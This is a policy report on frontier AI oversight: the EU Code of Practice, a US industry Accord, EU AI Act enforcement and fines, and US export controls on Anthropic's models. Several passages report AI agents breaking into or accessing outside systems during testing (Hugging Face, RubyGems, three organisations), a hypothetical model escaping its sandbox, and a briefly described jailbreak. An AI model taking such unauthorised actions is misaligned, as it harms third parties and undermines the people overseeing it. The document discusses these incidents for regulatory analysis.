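The developer has to update the report when it has reason to believe this has happened. For its most capable model on the market, it normally sends an update at least every six months, even without a known problem. The reports could give officials a much better view of the industry than companies' public statements do, but they are long and technical, so their value depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to read them critically.

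### Responsibility and whistleblowers

A developer has to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. Research and product executives are responsible for the risks in their areas. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. An internal audit team or outside reviewers check whether the whole process works, and a committee of the board or another independent body oversees it. The developer must give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The separation matters because a head of product rewarded for releasing a model on time has a reason to interpret its test results favourably.

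Employees may notice problems that never reach the board. Signatories must tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and must not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

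The directive protects people through the national laws of EU countries, but many of the relevant researchers work in California. Those researchers can rely on their company's promise under the Code and on California's SB 53, which protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

### Who signed the Code

More than two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed all three chapters. No Chinese developers were on the list. The Commission adds companies that sign later.

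Google signed the Code despite concerns that parts of it depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals or expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act.

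For developers that don't sign the Code and must show compliance by other means, the Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the developer's own measures with those in the Code. A developer that refuses to sign may therefore still work through the chapter, at least on paper. It is also likely to receive more requests for information, because officials know less about how it complies. Meta's objection is stronger against details that the Act doesn't mention, such as a review every 12 months, than against the main procedure, since Article 55 itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models against cyberattacks.

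### The Accord's four layers

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later led the drafting of the American alternative. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it and, with administration officials, reportedly helped shape the text.

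President Trump published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
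2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Large companies already use a similar arrangement for financial and operational risks. Managers run the controls, a separate team monitors them, auditors check both, and the board oversees all three. The arrangement works best when each layer can report problems without going through the people responsible for them, so under the Accord the auditors report to a board committee.

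The clause on hacking follows the testing incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed. The Code covers the same danger under loss of control and security, but the Accord states it more directly.

### Six companies and seven signatures

Reports differ on whether six or seven parties signed the Accord, because it has seven signatures but only six are from companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump as saying, "I signed it as president."

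Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the plan the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the six companies and four points are the same.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Only three of the largest developers accepted both the whole Code and the Accord:

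| Company | Code of Practice, August 2025 list | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole Code | Signed |
| Google | Whole Code | Signed |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon | Whole Code | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Whole Code | Did not sign |

### The dates of 3 December

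The Accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. The White House then published a set of dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

| Date | Commitment |
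|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

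The commitment on the board is weaker than the others because companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters and published in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the published commitments don't include making their findings public.

Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for a frontier developer. The auditor needs staff who understand both large models and corporate controls, and security good enough to handle confidential material. Companies that already work with outside evaluators may extend those contracts. This would meet the deadline, but testing a model's abilities is a different job from checking whether a company's controls work.

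### The two compared layer by layer

| Layer | Accord | Code's safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems | Assessment of four named risks and any others found, with risk tiers, safeguards and security for the weights |
| Internal check | A team that checks whether the controls work | An executive who monitors the risks, plus an assurance role such as internal audit |
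| External check | An auditor or evaluator of the controls | Outside evaluators of the model, in most cases, and outside security reviews; outside auditors of the whole process where appropriate |
| Board | An independent committee that receives reports and ensures repairs | A board committee or another independent body that oversees the process |
| Standard | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 | The Code's measures and the developer's own tiers |
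| Report to government | None among the four layers | The framework and the Model Report |
| Whistleblowers | No protection among the four layers | Yearly information for staff and a ban on retaliation |

Every company that signed the Accord is supposed to have an outsider check its controls, whereas a signatory of the Code can often rely on its own audit team to review the process as a whole. The Code is more demanding on most other points, mainly because officials can compare what the developer has written with what it has done.

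### An audit without a standard

An auditor compares evidence with a standard and reports where they differ. A financial auditor can say that a company overstated its profits because accounting rules define how to calculate them. The Accord's auditors have to judge whether safety controls are "working", but no agreed rule defines that term. If a monitoring system catches 95% of a model's attempts to reach outside computers, one auditor could call it a success, while another could call it a failure because a single missed attempt might cause a break-in.

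The deadlines make the problem worse, since companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. The standards are also internal, so six companies could write six different ones. An auditor that helps write a company's standard will later judge its own work. In finance, American law bars the auditors of listed companies from designing the accounting systems they audit.

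Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the White House deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Another professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without rules, auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't. Both writers belong to an industry that could profit from formal requirements, but their concern is reasonable, because developers choose and pay their auditors and can look for ones that are cheap and easy to satisfy. Congress faced the same problem in accounting after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and in 2002 it created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

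Defenders of the Accord can reply that standards often follow practice. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and what the auditors learn in 2027 could help. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own written rules, which would still reveal if a monitoring team described in them didn't exist. Auditors can also borrow from existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, though it covers the management process and doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be.

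Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, thinks the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, wants legal liability and regulation instead, because he thinks the race between developers pushes them into unsafe decisions whose consequences the public bears.

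Rugaber and colleagues also report that the companies already take some of the measures in the Accord or had previously promised to. Whether the Accord adds anything therefore depends mainly on the external auditors. It could improve safety without any new law if they get access to internal records and can report serious failures to independent directors, but it will have changed very little if they only confirm that the right documents exist.

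### Developers that set their own limits

The Code sets a standard, but developers set an important part of it themselves: the thresholds for each risk tier. Two companies could therefore put the same model in different tiers and both follow the procedure correctly. A developer that wants to release a model also has an incentive to set the threshold just above what the model can do.

Competition can weaken a threshold too. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, one careless company could lower the standard for others. It is uncertain whether the AI Office would accept such an adjustment, since the Code requires a signatory to judge the risk of its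 own model acceptable and makes no exception for risks that a rival has already created.

Regulators in older industries set more of the limits themselves. Designers of large aircraft, for example, generally have to show that a catastrophic system failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this rate because they have decades of data on parts that fail in fairly predictable ways. Nobody has comparable data on AI models, and a limit written in 2025 might have been useless for the models of 2026.

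The best argument for letting developers set the risk tiers is that they know their models better than officials do and can revise a framework faster than legislators can revise a law. The Code also limits their freedom by requiring the tiers to be measurable and justified, and the AI Office can compare them across companies. But this comparison happens mostly out of public view, because signatories have to publish at most summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports. A common minimum standard for the most dangerous abilities, with developers free to set stricter ones, would keep much of the flexibility and make their decisions easier to check.

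### How researchers have graded the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025. It used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

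Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified which abilities would make them pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted every best practice found across the twelve frameworks would score 52%. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. If the AI Office takes that to mean the best that AI companies already do, a framework could qualify and still fall well short of what SaferAI expects.

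The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies on their frameworks and on areas such as current harms, governance and information sharing. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta and xAI each received a D.

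Both organisations worked mainly from public documents, so their grades may be too low for a company that does careful work in private and too high for one with a polished framework. SaferAI's percentages also depend on how it weighted the criteria. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which signed it. These ratings came out the same month as the Code, so they can't show whether following it improves a framework.

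## How the European Commission enforces the AI Act

The European Commission can demand documents that developers have not published, whereas outside researchers can grade only what is public. It can also test a model itself, restrict the model's availability in the EU and fine the developer. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent information requests to more than 30 developers, but there was no public sign that it had fined a developer or issued an order against a model.

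Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the Commission has "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. A national authority can ask the Commission to use these powers but cannot use them itself. Developers therefore avoid different interpretations of the rules in the 27 member states, but no other authority can step in if the Commission is slow to act.

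| Power | What normally comes first | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | A need to assess compliance | A fine for failing to answer, or for a wrong or misleading answer |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | A fine for refusing access |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Often a structured dialogue with the developer | Changes to the model, or its removal from the EU market |
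| Impose a fine (Article 101) | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What can start a case

The AI Office can act on its own initiative, for example after reading a weak Model Report or a news story about an incident. Under Article 89, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a company that builds on a model can also complain to the Office about the model's developer. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions involved and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. A company that cannot get the technical information it needs for its own product would have reason to complain.

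高 reports that the Commission runs separate online tools for these companies, for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public. The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable for safety cases, because customers rarely see a developer's internal tests.

The scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority to support an alert, because the consequences for a developer can be serious. The panel can also ask for information from a developer. According to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025), the AI Office first checks that the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and may then prepare a decision for the Commission.

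The Commission does not have to act on an alert or a complaint. A company whose complaint led to formal proceedings has the right to comment before the Commission closes those proceedings without a fine.

### Requests for information

The Commission's first formal step is usually a written request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it request the documentation the developer must already keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer before sending the request. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for the answers.

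Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined for refusing a Commission request even if it has broken no other rule. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the main duties. A developer with a safe model could therefore face a larger fine than it expects for careless paperwork.

### Simple requests and binding decisions

Under EU competition law, the Commission can make two kinds of information request. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision, but it can challenge that decision in court.

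The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act adopts this distinction between simple requests and decisions for AI systems. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, a simple request must state that the company has "no obligation to provide the information requested". A decision must mention the right to have the Court of Justice review it.

Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between voluntary and compulsory requests. It says the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Yet Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's first letters to developers were titled "Simple request for information". A developer that ignored one could argue that the Commission had chosen a label that normally means an answer is voluntary.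 Developers would still be wise to treat the letters as compulsory, because the wording of Article 91 is against that argument and silence would give the Commission a reason to evaluate the model.

For some later steps, the Commission clearly needs a decision. These include requiring access to a model and making a developer's promises binding.

### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate their systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it first consults the member states' AI Board.

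The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's decision must specify what access it wants and by when. Depending on the purpose of the test, it can ask for:

- the programming interface, at a minimum speed and capacity
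- the model's weights or source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- any level of access that the developer's own employees have

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, because the developer could otherwise learn what officials were looking for and adjust the model before they finished. The developer also may not slow the model down or limit it in ways that would spoil the evaluation.

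The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider any ownership ties they have with developers and any contracts from at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. This flexibility is probably necessary because there are few qualified evaluators, and many of them have worked for developers. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can dismiss the expert because of that objection only if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

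### Orders to change, restrict or recall a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate":

1. The developer takes steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative.
2. The developer reduces a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
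3. The developer restricts the model's availability on the market, withdraws it or recalls it.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. The second lets the Commission make a developer add safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after evaluating the model, which could take months. The third requires no prior evaluation, so on paper the Commission can restrict a model sooner than it can order specific safeguards. It would still have to justify such a drastic step as necessary.

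Withdrawing a model means no longer supplying it, while recalling it also covers copies people already have. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do both by cutting off access from the EU, but the developer of an open model can do little more than take down the official download.

The AI Office can start a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, if tests showed that a model could easily break out of a restricted environment, its developer might promise to remove internet access from the product until outside evaluators had checked a new safeguard. Making that promise binding would be faster than imposing a contested order, and the Commission could reopen a related case if the developer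 broke it.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures in emergencies, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a "prima facie" infringement, meaning one that seems likely on first examination. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. A developer might challenge this power in court, because Article 101 only authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings on fines. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already gives it the power to restrict a model.

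### The developer's right to reply

Developers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, according to Springlex (2024). An authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is urgent.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of no more than 50 pages. Evidence can go in annexes, which do not count towards the limit. The developer can ask for more time, but must do so before the deadline and give reasons.

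After receiving the findings, the developer can also see the evidence in the Commission's file, but access is restricted because the file may contain complaints or technical data from its rivals. The developer's own staff get the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents from them too. Any of these advisers who takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must promptly tell the Commission.

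If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by decision. It can reopen the case, for example if the developer supplied misleading information or the model's risks change significantly.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continued, from the day it stopped. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in the EU courts does not count toward these limits. For example, if a developer stops withholding a document on 1 September 2026 and the Commission takes no formal step, the power to fine lapses on 1 September 2031. An information request about the matter on 1 September 2028 would move that date to 1 September 2033.

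### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine requires intent or negligence. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Above that figure, the percentage sets the ceiling.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
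|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

The start-up in the first row could be fined up to three quarters of its annual turnover. The Act's separate rules on AI systems cap fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 does not. The Commission must still keep a fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It also takes into account commitments a developer has made, including those in the Code of Practice, so signing the Code has a modest benefit.

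Turnover includes sales outside Europe and sales unrelated to AI. In *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the law firm Freshfields describes fines under the Act as based on the turnover of the whole group. On that reading, the maximum fine for a Google model depends on the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

Under Article 99, companies can be fined up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, as the table in *Enforcement & Penalties* shows. Articles about the Act often mistakenly give 7% as the maximum for general-purpose model developers too. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is 3%, or €600 million, rather than €1.4 billion.

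A developer can still face the higher maximum fine for a product it builds on its model. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibited practices have included offering, without reasonable safeguards, systems that produce non-consensual intimate images of real people, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that offers such a chatbot could be fined under the 7% rule, and also under the 3% rule if it failed to document the model.

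Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws are daily charges that accumulate until a company complies. But the article sets no rate or conditions for them, so a developer would have a good argument against paying them in a case about a model.

### Review by the EU courts

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals risks paying more. Companies normally start in the General Court, within two months of learning of the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so a developer told to withdraw a model would have to ask the judges for a suspension.

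These cases can be slow. In a competition case, the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 over its shopping service, but the final judgment came only in September 2024. A model released today would be obsolete well before a dispute like that ended. The fine would still be worth imposing as a deterrent, but protecting the public from a particular model depends on interim measures and commitments.

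### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents non-European developers in the EU. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests that week, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying she is ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

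The letters went to more than 30 developers and had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the safety questions, which covered how developers protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. According to Mätzler, developers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their duties under Article 55.

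The 30 letters went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news agency Agence Europe. For many recipients, the request was a first contact with the regulator rather than an accusation. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the AI Office now expects developers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

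### The recall warning and the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had misused a German-language wiki and targeted the software registry RubyGems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". He was describing a power in the Act and did not announce a case. Cornelißen now considers a recall conceivable, though unlikely.

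At the time, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. Virkkunen said in October at a summit in Dublin that both had, because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The requests concern the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

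*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both call this an investigation, which is accurate in everyday language. Legally, the Commission can send requests, and even test a model, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, and none of these reports mentions such proceedings. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August letters on safety, so the two companies may have received their letters in that first round.

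### Whether the powers reach a model in testing

Unlike many other recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that their incidents fall outside the AI Office's powers because they happened during testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the Office can use those powers over a model that is not yet on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, explains that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. This makes it hard to apply to a model that has never been for sale, even one that has broken into a real company's computers.

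The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This makes sense as policy, because some of the worst accidents may happen before release. The Commission's view is harder to reconcile with the exemption for research and testing in Article 2(8), which a court would have to interpret.

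The answer may also depend on which power the Commission uses. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market has no effect if the model was never on that market. Information requests are more promising, since both companies sell other models in the EU and have to show that their safety procedures work. An escape during testing is relevant evidence about those procedures even if the escaped model is exempt.

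Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab suggests that the AI Office use the Code to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Pandit also wants regulators to say what they might demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. He sees market restrictions as one of the strongest tools in the Act, but notes that a developer can respond by saying that it has fixed the problem or switched models.

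### Thirty-six people and more than 30 developers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, Stan reported in July. That is about one person for each developer that received a letter.

If such a unit formed six teams of six, and each team spent 20 working days on a model, it could evaluate about 66 models in a year of 220 working days. That is within the range of 50 to 100 systemic-risk models that probably existed by late 2026, but the estimate assumes that the staff do nothing else. They also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and write information requests, so full evaluations will have to be rare.

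The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help the unit with testing, and the Commission can hire outside experts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. These tests could give the Commission an independent view of the models' hacking capabilities without a formal evaluation under Article 92.

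Even with access to a model's weights, Commission officials know less about the model than its developer does. The developer's engineers know how they trained it, which instructions bring out its best performance and where earlier versions behaved strangely, while officials have to discover this or ask. A Commission test that reveals a dangerous ability would still be strong evidence that the model has it, but if a test finds nothing, the officials may have missed something. The AI Office will probably do best by repeating the tests in a developer's Model Report, where it can see exactly what the developer did and check whether it gets the same results.

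The July 2026 amendment says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to provide money, technical expertise and political backing so the office can act immediately.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The amendment left the powers over models in Articles 91 to 93 largely as they were. Its main effect on the AI Office is to extend the office's responsibility for AI systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives consistency and the wide reach of these systems as the reasons. The AI Office is now the only authority for two groups of systems:

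- systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or another company in its group, developed both
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act

The Commission supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI developed both the product and the model. If a Danish start-up builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the Danish authorities supervise that tool. National authorities also supervise systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, courts, police, border control and financial institutions, even where one company developed both the product and the model.

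If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate. The office has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't.

The AI Office also has powers over these systems that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order the company to preserve documents and, if they establish a breach, charge it for the cost of the investigation. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

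The same officials can now examine both a chatbot and the model inside it, which is useful when either could have caused a problem. The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before investigating a system, but it can use its market surveillance powers earlier. However, the most demanding rules on systems, those for high-risk uses, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Inspections are also limited to premises in the EU, while most leading developers train their models in the United States.

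### Too slow or too heavy

Critics who want stricter enforcement point out that the Commission has so far mostly written letters. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, calls information requests "a necessary first step" that is not enough to enforce the Act. A developer may also have replaced a model twice by the time it has answered a request, received findings and replied to them. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that, until August 2027, the Commission lacks full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025.

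The Commission replies that it has "everything in place" and that the Act is fully enforced. The second claim is premature because the Act has not yet led to any known penalty. A better defence is that the powers were four months old in early December, and a fine based on a hasty investigation would be easy to overturn in court. Losing the first case could weaken the AI Office for years. This justifies delaying fines much better than it justifies delaying action on urgent risks, for which the Commission has given itself the power to take interim measures.

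Industry objects that the powers go too far. CCIA Europe (2026), an association whose members include several of the largest American technology companies, told the Commission in April that its draft rules on evaluations and fines needed "significant improvements". The final rules are intrusive. A developer may have to hand over its source code and weights, turn off its logs and answer the Commission's findings within three weeks.

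The Commission can reply that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, that officials and experts must protect trade secrets, and that developers can ask for extensions and go to court. This is a fair answer to concerns about deadlines, but it is less reassuring about model weights, because a thief who copied them from an evaluator could keep them despite any confidentiality agreement the evaluator had signed. The Commission could avoid most of that risk by testing models on the developer's own computers, which its rules already allow.

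## How the United States enforces without a statute on AI models

A developer that ignores the June 2026 order or the Accord faces no fine under either. During 2026 the Trump administration instead pressured developers by using export controls and military purchasing law against Anthropic and by asking OpenAI to hold back a new model. Critics on the left and the right say the result is a de facto licensing system.

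### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that he barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export or transfer, and risked civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. Lutnick did not explain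 why the restrictions were necessary.

This was an "is-informed" letter addressed to a single company. Just Security says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one for an AI model, and for access to a model, was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

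The two sides explain the letter differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over a flaw this narrow would stop nearly all new releases if the government treated every developer the same way.

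A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed the company, saying it had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the flaw was.

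### How a ban on foreign nationals reaches everyone

Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day, although Lutnick had not ordered it to stop serving Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The licence requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. According to the Harvard Law Review, the rules treat as foreign anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status, which it had no way to check in real time.

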